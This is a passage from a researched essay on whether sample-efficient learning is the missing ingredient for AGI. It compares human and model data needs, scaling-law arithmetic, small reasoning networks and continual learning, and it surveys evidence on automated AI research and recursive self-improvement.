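The later agent EfficientZero V2 (2024) raised the mean to 243 per cent and the median to 129 per cent, and *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still listed it as the record holder. Other recent agents remain below human level on the median. *DyMoDreamer* (2025), for example, reports a mean of 156.6 per cent but a median of 71.3 per cent.

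A person with two hours of practice is also still a beginner. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that human world records average about 123,000 per cent on the same scale, and that no agent had reached 80 per cent of the records on average. That comparison includes agents with no limit on their practice, some of which trained on 100 billion frames. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) converts this to 52.7 years of continuous play.

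EfficientZero trains from scratch on each game, which produces 26 separate specialists. Training one agent on all the games can make it much worse. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports this problem with UniZero, another agent that plans in a learned model. The single model in *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) had more success, averaging 110.4 per cent of the human score, compared with 114.2 per cent for STORM, which trains a separate model for each game. One network can therefore learn dozens of games from little data with hardly any loss in performance, but that is still far from being able to learn a job such as bookkeeping.

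### The Tiny Recursive Model

Chollet designed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to go with his definition. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or extend a line until it hits an obstacle. The puzzles require no language or schooling. They assume only knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry, which Chollet considers close to innate.

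*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network built at Samsung that did surprisingly well on these puzzles with only about 7 million parameters. The network keeps the puzzle, its current answer and some numerical working notes in memory. It revises the notes six times and then the answer once, and it goes through this cycle three times in each round of improvement, for up to 16 rounds.

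Jolicoeur-Martineau compared it with large language models of the time on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of puzzles, and on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Large models have since improved a great deal on both sets. They can also write letters and explain tax law, whereas the small network can only fill in grids.

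Even among grid puzzles, its design suits some tasks much better than others. One version solved 87.4 per cent of very hard Sudokus after training on only 1,000 of them, but solved none of the mazes. Its connections between squares depend only on the squares' positions, which works well on a small grid of fixed size. A version with the more flexible connections of a transformer solved 85.3 per cent of the mazes but only 74.7 per cent of the Sudokus. Making the network deeper also lowered its Sudoku score, probably because a larger network can more easily memorise a small set of examples.

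The network is less sample-efficient on ARC than the number of puzzles suggests. Jolicoeur-Martineau made about 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by swapping colours and by turning, reflecting or shifting the grids. Through these copies, the developer taught the network that a puzzle's rule usually stays the same under such changes. Chollet had tried to choose puzzles that would make it hard to generate extra data. The final answer is the one that the network gives most often across the copies, and *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that this voting raised the score substantially.

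The network also receives a learned code that identifies each puzzle, and the same study found that it can't work without one. A new puzzle has no code at first. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) suggests that adapting the network to new puzzles requires further training of both the codes and the rest of the network, whereas a person can see the rule from three examples.

### What the narrow learners leave open

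EfficientZero and the Tiny Recursive Model show that efficient learning in one domain is not enough for AGI. Few people would defend the opposite claim, but it is easy to assume when a new agent beats people after two hours of practice. Both systems are efficient partly because of assumptions that suit a particular kind of task, and the Sudoku network shows that these can be useless on another task. If researchers have to find new assumptions for every domain, they are still supplying much of the general intelligence.

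Neither system is a test of the claim that efficient learning across all domains is enough, because nobody has built a machine that learns that way. Sutskever's point about mathematics and programming is a good reason to think one method could cover many domains, since people learn both. A separate question is how far today's machines are from human efficiency, and how much of the difference comes from what people already know.

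### An ideal learner on its first day

Suppose engineers solve the computing problem and switch on a machine that makes perfect use of everything it observes. It has no data, goals or teacher when a manager asks it to prepare a tax return.

Although the machine can learn everything, it can't do anything on its first day. It can't understand the request, because even a perfect learner has to encounter a language before it can use it. Nothing about dogs implies the word "dog". Any other arbitrary fact also has to be encountered before it can be known. For example, a directory of 10,000 random seven-digit telephone numbers contains about 230,000 bits of information, and no learning method can reproduce it from less.

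The missing data may be the easiest thing to supply. Engineers could give the machine a library, or add the perfect learning method to one of today's language models. This last-ingredient version of the claim is much more plausible than the version in which the learner starts with nothing. The machine would know tax law from the start, but not this client's affairs or the unwritten habits of the office.

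A sample-efficient learner would also have to explore, because watching isn't always enough. Suppose a clerk always turns two keys before opening a cabinet. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't tell from a thousand recordings whether both keys are necessary, but it could find out by turning only one. Exploration can be difficult even in a simple game. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the player scores only by getting all the way across, so even a perfect learner would have no rewards to learn from if it never crossed. *DyMoDreamer* explains that an agent that moves at random will almost certainly never cross within the Atari 100k limit. It therefore makes the agent's early choices far less random in that game, to stop it from wandering about.

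Sample-efficient learning also does not supply an objective. Solomonoff's method predicts what will happen but does not rank outcomes as better or worse. Chollet's formal model assumes that a system aims to become skilled at its tasks, and he says he does not try to explain why it would. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, uses Solomonoff's predictions to choose the actions with the highest expected reward, but somebody still has to decide what earns a reward. That decision could be fairly simple for a tax return, but harder for running a school, because people disagree about what the goal should be.

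Once a machine has a goal, it needs feedback on how well it is doing. Sutskever gave the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours, largely because the teenager can tell straight away when the driving is going badly. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how well things are going. It lets a chess program learn from losing a piece without waiting to lose the game. Sutskever thinks models could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly.

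Some feedback is slow for any learner. A doctor who wants to know whether a new treatment prevents a disease from returning within five years has to wait five years to find out. A perfect learner might need fewer patients and could design a better trial, but it would still have to wait. Some people argue that nothing can replace this kind of practice in the real world.

Finally, the machine has to remember what it learns. To keep his formula simple, Chollet assumes that a system starts each task with no memory beyond what its developers built in. A machine could therefore score perfectly on his measure and still forget accountancy when it began to study law. He says the formula could be extended to lifelong learning, which an AGI would need because many jobs require knowledge from several fields at once.

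How soon the machine became an AGI would depend on all of this. Patel guessed that a new researcher at Sutskever's company becomes productive in about six months. If the machine needed that long for each of 1,000 occupations, learning them one after another would take 500 years. A thousand copies could learn them all in six months, and if the copies could combine their memories, each could then do every job. Sutskever would call the machine superintelligent the day it was switched on. Under a definition that requires it to match capable people at their work, it would become an AGI only after this training, which could take decades in medicine.

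## How much more data machines need than people, and why

The claim that sample-efficient learning is the last ingredient needed for AGI assumes that today's models learn much less efficiently than people do. Everyone agrees that models train on far more data than people do, but not on the reason. Models may be worse at learning, or the usual comparison may be unfair because the person is already educated and the network starts from nothing.

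### What the figures count

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is about 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times. (A word is slightly more than one token, but that hardly matters for ratios this large.)

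The human figure counts only language, not everything else people see, hear and feel. Models train on text that covers law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, and they end up with far broader knowledge than any one person. So part of the ratio reflects how much more models learn. Patel's definition of sample efficiency avoids this problem because it is the amount of data a learner needs to become competent in a given field.

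Driving is one such field. Patel says a teenager can learn it with about 20 hours of practice. He thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager, even counting all 16 years of the teenager's earlier life as training data.

That factor depends on the company. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised system. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 6.7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours, so Waymo's fleet has about 74 times as much experience and Tesla's about 3,700 times. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Miles driven are only a rough guide to training data, since most driving is uneventful and a company needn't train on all of it. Self-driving cars also have to meet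 a higher standard, because few people would accept a robot taxi that drove only as well as a teenager with 20 hours of practice.

### Whether larger models would close the gap

Larger models learn more from each token, but Patel uses the Chinchilla formula to argue that no increase in size would make them as efficient as people. If that argument is wrong, models might become as efficient as people once they are as large as the human brain, which has about 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons). Patel supposes that the largest models have about 5 trillion parameters, so they would need to be 20 times larger if one synapse is equivalent to one parameter.

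Call the formula's size term P and its data term Q, so that the loss above the floor is P + Q. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. Suppose a developer makes the model 1 per cent larger and uses 1 per cent less text, which leaves compute unchanged. P falls by about *a* per cent of its value, and Q rises by about *b* per cent of its value. At the best division of compute these changes cancel, so

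aP = bQ, or P = (b/a)Q

With infinitely many parameters, P disappears. The loss then stays the same if the data term grows from Q to Q + P, which is (1 + b/a)Q. Because the data term is proportional to D^(−b), the amount of text can shrink by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28, the factor is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues calculated from the formula that the best model for Gopher's training budget would have 40 billion parameters. That budget would be enough to train it on 2.4 trillion tokens. An infinitely large model would reach the same loss with about 280 billion tokens, which is still 1,400 times as many as a person encounters.

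The result changes little with other constants. The refitted values from Besiroglu and colleagues, *a* = 0.348 and *b* = 0.366, give a factor of 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) treats the two exponents as equal for a different collection of web text. The factor is then 2^(1/b), which rises from about 7 to about 12 as *b* falls from 0.35 to 0.28.

By the original formula, an infinitely large model trained on only 200 million tokens would have a loss of about 3.47. Its average uncertainty would equal that of a choice among 32 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for Chinchilla. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

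The derivation is correct, but the formula assumes that developers don't repeat text. Someone with little text and plenty of compute would train on the same text many times and adjust the training method accordingly. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticizes compute-optimal scaling laws in general for assuming that text never runs out. Patel's result also requires the terms for model size and data to be separate. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law that couples them and, in most of its tests, predicts the loss of unseen models more accurately than Chinchilla's law.

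Loss is also a poor measure of what people learn, since they become highly skilled while remaining worse than a small version of GPT-3 at predicting text. The formula gives the amount of data a model needs to match another model's loss, not the amount it would need to match a person's skill.

### The case that the comparison is unfair

A teenager who starts driving lessons already knows what roads, pedestrians and brakes are. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much this kind of prior knowledge helps people play an unfamiliar video game. They replaced ladders, keys and monsters with plain blocks, added other blocks as distractions and hid which surfaces the player could stand on. In one version they rotated the game by 90 degrees, so gravity pulled sideways.

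When the researchers masked the main visual cues at once, people took more than 20 minutes to finish, up from under two, and explored almost at random. A learning program tested on a smaller game did about as well without most of these cues, because it had never used them. Making similar things look different did slow it down.

A tenfold slowdown is much smaller than the usual gap between people and programs that learn from scratch. But the players still knew that objects persist and that they probably controlled one thing on the screen, so the experiment measures only part of how much their earlier learning helped.

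Pedro Tsividis and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2021 and gave a program some of the knowledge people have. Their program, EMPA, was built on the assumptions that a game contains objects that can move and collide, and that some of them pursue goals. It learned 90 Atari-style games about as quickly as people did, within minutes of play. This is good evidence that a machine with suitable prior knowledge can learn a game at human speed. However, EMPA was not a neural network and did not learn these assumptions itself. Its programmers supplied them and chose ones that suit this kind of game.

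The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, accepts that comparing a teenager's driving lessons with Waymo's data is unfair. For a fairer comparison, he suggests giving a general learning algorithm 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, and then 30 hours of driving. Byrnes thinks no existing algorithm would learn to drive this way. If one could, he argues, the car companies would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what they did.

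One answer is that the resulting network would be too large to run on a car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, and the brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. A small network can need far more data than Patel's factor of 8.5 suggests, because that factor assumes the best balance between size and data. Under the Chinchilla formula, if a network is so small that its size term alone exceeds the target loss, no amount of data will let it reach that target. Nobody has run the experiment, but Byrnes doubts that size or computing cost is the real obstacle.

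People may also learn more from each experience because they can imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently. EfficientZero did something similar when it planned in its own model of an Atari game. Dreamer 4, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, learned a simulator of Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recordings and then practised inside it. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the real game, and it outperformed earlier agents that had used 100 times more data. Language models mostly learn by RL on real attempts, so they don't get this benefit.

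Byrnes thinks such results are weaker evidence about people than they seem. Even if AlphaZero had played only 100 of its 40 million or more games on a real board and imagined the rest, he would still count all of them. People can't take in much else while they replay a game in their heads, and nobody has time to imagine 40 million games.

### What evolution and the senses could have supplied

Patel argues that billions of years of evolution are not the human equivalent of pretraining, because the genome is too small to store what pretraining produces. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and only 1 or 2 per cent of it codes for proteins. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up several terabytes. He thinks evolution is more likely to have found good settings and objectives for learning, while each person's brain still has to learn the equivalent of the parameters.

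This rules out a genome that contains a trained network, but a useful prior can be very short. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) first trained a network on grids that contained no language and changed according to simple, randomly chosen rules. The network then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from scratch. The first stage used only about 160 million tokens, yet it helped more than a first stage with ten times as much web text. The gain is tiny compared with a factor of 50,000, but it shows that knowledge needn't take up much space to speed up later learning.

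The senses might explain more. A child's eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10^15 bits by the age of 12, according to an estimate based on recordings from guinea-pig eyes. Forty trillion tokens of text contain about 1.6 × 10^14 bits if each token carries four bits. By this count, the child has received 15 times as much information as a model trained on that text.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), Branwen calls the raw figure meaningless because most of what people see is repetitive. Someone who looks at a computer screen for an hour receives nearly the same picture every second. Patel puts sensory input at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. He argues that those tokens can't be what makes people clever, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. He also thinks deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far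 fewer than 200 million words.

Byrnes makes the same argument and notes that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the brain's sensory data. By that figure, a blind twelve-year-old has received at most 2.4 × 10^13 bits, about a seventh of what the text contains. So people can become fully intelligent on less raw information than a language model gets. But a factor of seven is much smaller than a factor of 50,000, and touch and hearing may be enough to teach a child about objects, causes and other people before the child learns the words for them.

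Patel's best reply is that even after pretraining, models need far more data than people to learn a new skill. If the trillions of tokens made up for evolution and childhood, a pretrained model should learn its next skill about as easily as an educated adult. Instead, developers pay hundreds of specialists in each field to write examples and marking schemes, for tasks as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. In RL, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would practise once or twice. Human priors don't explain this part of the gap, though developers may be buying so much data partly because they want a very reliable product.

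### Getting more from the same text

Developers have had little reason to use text sparingly while it was plentiful. That is changing, because the text on the web grows by only 3 per cent a year, far more slowly than compute, according to *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* by Kim, Kotha and colleagues. The paper investigates how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. Most of its models were trained on 200 million tokens, the same as Patel's figure for a human childhood.

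Training on the same text several times helped at first. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text. After too many passes, though, the models overfitted, matching the training text so closely that they predicted new text worse. Making the models larger also stopped helping, and the best loss from standard methods was 3.75.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues then increased weight decay, a technique that keeps pulling a network's parameters towards zero and so makes memorising harder. Large models did best with about 30 times the usual amount. Their loss now fell steadily with size, following the curve

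L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The exponent is three times Chinchilla's, so the size term shrinks much faster once training makes better use of the data.

Finally, they trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions. Three small networks together did better than the curve predicts for a single network of any size, possibly because each learns to use different patterns in the text. The table shows how much less data each method needs to match the standard one.

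| Method | Basis | Saving in data |
|---|---|---|
| One network of 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | Trained | 2.09x |
| One infinitely large network, strong weight decay | Extrapolated | 2.29x |
| Five networks of 1.4 billion parameters | Trained | 3.75x |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large networks | Extrapolated | 5.17x |

The group's headline figure of 5.17 is therefore a prediction, and the group achieved 3.75. Running many networks at once takes a lot of computation, but a single small network trained on text generated by eight others kept 83 per cent of their advantage. Kim, Kotha and colleagues expect similar savings with more text, though they tested at most 1.6 billion tokens. In separate experiments, *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) also found that averaging several networks delays overfitting and can work better than one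 larger network on the same budget.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger saving of 12.9x with 100 million tokens. Its method saves copies of a network at many points in training, teaches each new copy partly from the predictions of the one before, and learns how much weight to give each copy's predictions. Most of the saving comes from older ideas, since a plain group of eight networks already achieved about 10x on the same measure. The 12.9x figure can't be compared directly with 5.17 because the baselines differ. Most of the researchers work for Q Labs, which runs the benchmark.

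A 12.9-fold saving would only reduce a 50,000-fold gap to about 3,900-fold. The system scored 49 per cent on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing gives about 25 per cent. (The test is unrelated to Chollet's ARC puzzles.) An adult who had encountered a similar amount of language would almost certainly do much better.

#### Language models on a child's budget

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The larger budget is roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. Entrants may go over the text ten times and use as much compute as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39 per cent of the text in the first edition was of a kind children plausibly encounter. The rest included material such as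 Wikipedia.

On the organisers' tests, the winning models of the 2023 BabyLM challenge beat some models trained on trillions of words. Of the 2025 systems trained on 10 million words, the best at language tasks learned to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and it changed which words it hid as training went on. Ordering the text from easy to hard, as schools do, has brought little improvement. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces that the 2026 edition adds Dutch and Chinese.

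BabyLM shows that a network can learn a good deal of language from about as many words as a child encounters. But several of its tests measure grammar. BLiMP, for example, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one. A model can do well on BLiMP and still be unable to follow an argument or plan a week's work.

### Branwen's proposal for a human-like network

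Branwen thinks that the brain learns efficiently because it is enormous compared with the data it receives, and that developers could imitate this. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training a network of 10 trillion to 100 trillion parameters on only about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible.

Trained by ordinary methods, such a network would memorise the text. Branwen's remedy is based on an effect called grokking. A small network trained on arithmetic may first memorise every answer and fail on new sums. After much more training, it sometimes begins to get new sums right because it has found the general rule. Weight decay, which shrinks parameters, makes this more likely because memorised answers tend to need large ones.

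Branwen would encourage the change by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Large steps would "catapult" the network out of a solution based on memorising, and small steps would let it settle into a better one. The finished network would remember few facts but generalise well. People fit this description, since they can rarely recite a page after reading it once, as language models sometimes can, but they make fewer baffling mistakes.

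Nobody has tested the proposal at close to this scale. The closest experiment is probably *q0*, which also raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles. It improved on a plain group of networks, but only from about 10x to 12x with the same number of passes over the text. It also used only 18 parameters per token, while Branwen's largest network would have about a million per word. The results of Kim, Kotha and colleagues are less encouraging. With strong weight decay, their models improved smoothly without overfitting first, and their curve predicts that an infinitely large network would have a loss only about 0.04 lower than one with 1.4 billion parameters.

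Branwen can reply that a small fall in average loss may hide a large gain on hard problems. The essay suggests a smaller experiment that would avoid this difficulty. Researchers would train small networks on arithmetic, score them only on the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems, and see whether errors fall faster with scale under the new method.

### Learning in context and learning on the job

It may be fairer to compare an educated adult with a pretrained model. Such a model can learn in context, adapting to examples or instructions in its input without changing its parameters. It can often use a new notation after one example, or an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the manual once. Branwen counts this, and experiments in which a model learned an unknown language from a book, among the narrow comparisons in which networks learn roughly as efficiently as people.

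On this view, pretraining is slow and takes a lot of data, but learning afterwards is quick. A child who already knows horses and stripes needs to hear the word "zebra" only once to learn it. But in-context learning is limited by how much text a model can take in at once, and the model loses what it learned this way when the session ends.

Patel argued in 2025 that this prevents models from doing most white-collar work. He had spent a lot of time trying to get language models to help with his podcast, and rated the results five out of ten even on tasks that should have suited them. A human assistant would have improved with practice. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became good after he had rewritten about four paragraphs, but by the next session it had lost what it had learned about his taste.

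Patel compared the situation to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. Nobody would learn to play from the notes, however good they became. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI will learn a job's details and preferences as well as a person does.

Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025). If four rewritten paragraphs were enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could save a collection of them and supply it at the start of every session. A programmer whose model keeps undoing an improvement could explain the improvement in a code comment. Mowshowitz also doubted the saxophone comparison, because a model's notes can run to hundreds of thousands of words and its user can restart it from the same state as often as needed. He added that people are expensive to train too, and that many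 employees cost their employers more than they bring in for years.

These methods, like an agent's notes to itself, work better for facts and preferences than for skills such as playing the saxophone. A developer can train such a skill into the model's parameters, but that brings back the problem of how much data each new skill takes.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the difference is one of degree. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he suggests that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like RL. Models could do the same, but they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment. He expects them to improve at both. If he is right, continual learning requires better sample efficiency but may not require a new kind of machine.

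Patel accepts that companies can automate a lot of work without sample-efficient learning. Suppose a skill costs $100,000 to teach one person and $1 billion to train into a model. Training the model is 10,000 times as expensive, but the cost per worker is the same once the company runs 10,000 copies, and it falls further with more. Spreading the cost this way works for tasks that come up often enough for developers to prepare for them. It may not work for a job that regularly brings new problems, because each problem may be too rare to justify the cost of training a model on it. Patel thinks even software engineering is such a job.

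## Whether scaled systems could invent what they lack

According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, AI companies plan to handle jobs whose problems are too rare to train on by first automating AI research and then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

This gives supporters of scaling an indirect argument. Scaled-up models needn't be AGIs themselves, as long as they do AI research well enough to find whatever methods AGI still requires. The original claim was that AGI needs no new ideas. Under the indirect argument, AGI may need several, but people don't have to supply them. Showing that language models lack continual learning would therefore refute the original claim but barely weaken the indirect argument.

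The argument has three premises:

1. A system that learns less efficiently than people can still do AI research well enough to make discoveries.
2. A search can find the missing method, because researchers can check whether a candidate works.
3. Slow experiments and scarce computing power won't hold up the search.

### Whether poor learners can discover good learning

Patel treats the first premise as an open question. He complains that people either dismiss the idea that AI could speed up AI research or assume that "God pops out the other end". Weak sample efficiency is a good reason to doubt the premise, because it should hurt most in work like research. Models became good at programming by training on an enormous amount of code, but nobody has written millions of examples of how to use a learning method that doesn't exist yet.

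One reply, made in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), is that a blind search can produce an efficient learner, as evolution did with humans. Evolution favoured people who hunted well on the savannah, and the way of learning that resulted turned out to work for reading and abstract mathematics too.

The example shows that such a search can succeed, but not that it would be practical. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years of animals living and dying in the real world, and out of millions of species it produced only one that does mathematics. AI researchers have big advantages over evolution, since they can choose a goal, measure progress towards it and change a whole design at once. Nobody knows whether these advantages make up for having so much less time.

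Sample efficiency is also fairly easy to check. Researchers can train a model with a new method on a fixed amount of text and see how well it does, which is how the q0 project measured its 12.9-fold saving. This makes sample efficiency a better target for automated search than good judgement in management. But checking takes a lot of computing power when a method shows its full benefit only at scale, as the transformer does.

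### How much AI research the companies have automated

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this in September 2026. Anthropic rates its research work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, where the AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction, but none was at AL5.

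According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built this index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, and that no standard method exists. The index also measures the share of work Claude leads, which may be very different from its share of progress. If that work is mostly routine, research may be only slightly faster.

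The indirect argument doesn't require AL5, because a person could still type "find a training method that needs a hundredth of the data" and leave the system to come up with the method. AL4 would be enough if it extended to tasks that hard.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

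The agents still needed a lot of human help. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI says people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power.

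Faster coding also speeds up only part of research. If writing code takes 40 per cent of a project's time and agents reduce that to nothing, the project goes only 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this problem, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude produces it.

Asking staff how much faster they work doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic relied on a staff survey in a risk report, but METR (2026) found in a May review that the survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before anyone fully automated it.

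### Agents that were given a question and no answer

The closest test of the indirect argument so far is in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The two papers' authors then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

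Both authors rejected the agents' papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, and had started from hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours and settled for weak negative results. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

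The agents could also ask for AI reviews of their drafts. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could use the models' judgements as a reward in RL, which would greatly help the indirect argument. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

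Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. Both companies have since released stronger models. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2026 couldn't do this kind of research unaided, but weak evidence about how long that will last.

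Agents do much better when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts, including training GPT-2-sized models quickly. It isn't clear whether finding the missing method depends more on open-ended research or on raising a score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much AI development depends on each.

### When research feeds on itself

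If AI speeds up research and research improves AI, progress could accelerate without any more people or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen. In their basic model, it happens if

d + p · q > 1

The letters d, p and q each give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a given level of ability takes less compute. Its direct effect on the amount of new improvement researchers find is d, which is usually below 1 because ideas get harder to find. Its effect on model capability is q, and the effect of capability on the amount of new improvement is p.

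The threshold is 1 because when efficiency is 10 per cent higher, improvements must also be 10 per cent larger to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. Suppose d is 0.4, p is 0.5 and q is 0.8. The total is 0.8, so progress slows unless a company adds people or chips. If better models raise p to 0.9, the total is 1.12 and progress speeds up by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the model using Epoch's capability index. They estimate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for one point of progress to lead to unlimited further progress. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9 per cent, though it has risen lately. At 9 per cent, one point of progress leads to roughly another 0.6 of a point, which leads to another 0.36, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 points.

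These numbers are rough. In July, two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026). The speed of progress doesn't settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and that a system can cross the threshold before anyone sees it accelerate.

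The indirect argument doesn't depend on crossing this threshold. It requires automated researchers to find a particular method, which they could do even if their progress were steady or slowing, as long as the method isn't too hard to find. Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee AGI either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy, and in their model the narrow capabilities can accelerate without the broad ones.

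The shortage of computing power for experiments is a more direct obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A thousand automated researchers could propose ideas much faster than a company could test them, and getting better at choosing which ideas to test would help only up to a point.

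An acceleration can also stop because AI improves only one part of a process. If training consists of two steps that each use half the compute, and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the total falls by only about half. Further improvements to that step then save almost no compute until someone improves the other.

### Data for the research, and data for everything else

Forethought calls an acceleration that comes from better software alone a "software intelligence explosion". Its *Data bottlenecks* essay asks whether a lack of data would prevent one and divides the future into three periods.

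Forethought thinks a lack of data could cause a serious delay before AI matches people at AI research. Companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of good research judgement. If skills learned through RL don't carry over well, companies may have to build training tasks for almost every part of a researcher's job.

Once the explosion starts, Forethought expects the amount of data to matter less, because better software can get the same ability from less data. Two other problems remain. The first is that companies now improve their data by paying experts for demonstrations, which stops working when the AI is better than the experts. The second is what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Models understand transformers so well because people have written so much about them. When an AI invents a replacement, nobody has written about it yet, so the AI may be worse at using its own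 invention than at using the method it replaced.

Forethought thinks both problems would slow progress but still let it accelerate, because they would slow every step by about the same factor. Suppose three breakthroughs would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and the pace still quickens. But this depends on the factor staying constant. If it grew from 1.5 to 3 to 6 as methods moved further from anything people had written about, every breakthrough would take 18 months. Forethought instead expects better learning methods to eliminate the slowdown, which is plausible but close to assuming that the search for such methods succeeds.

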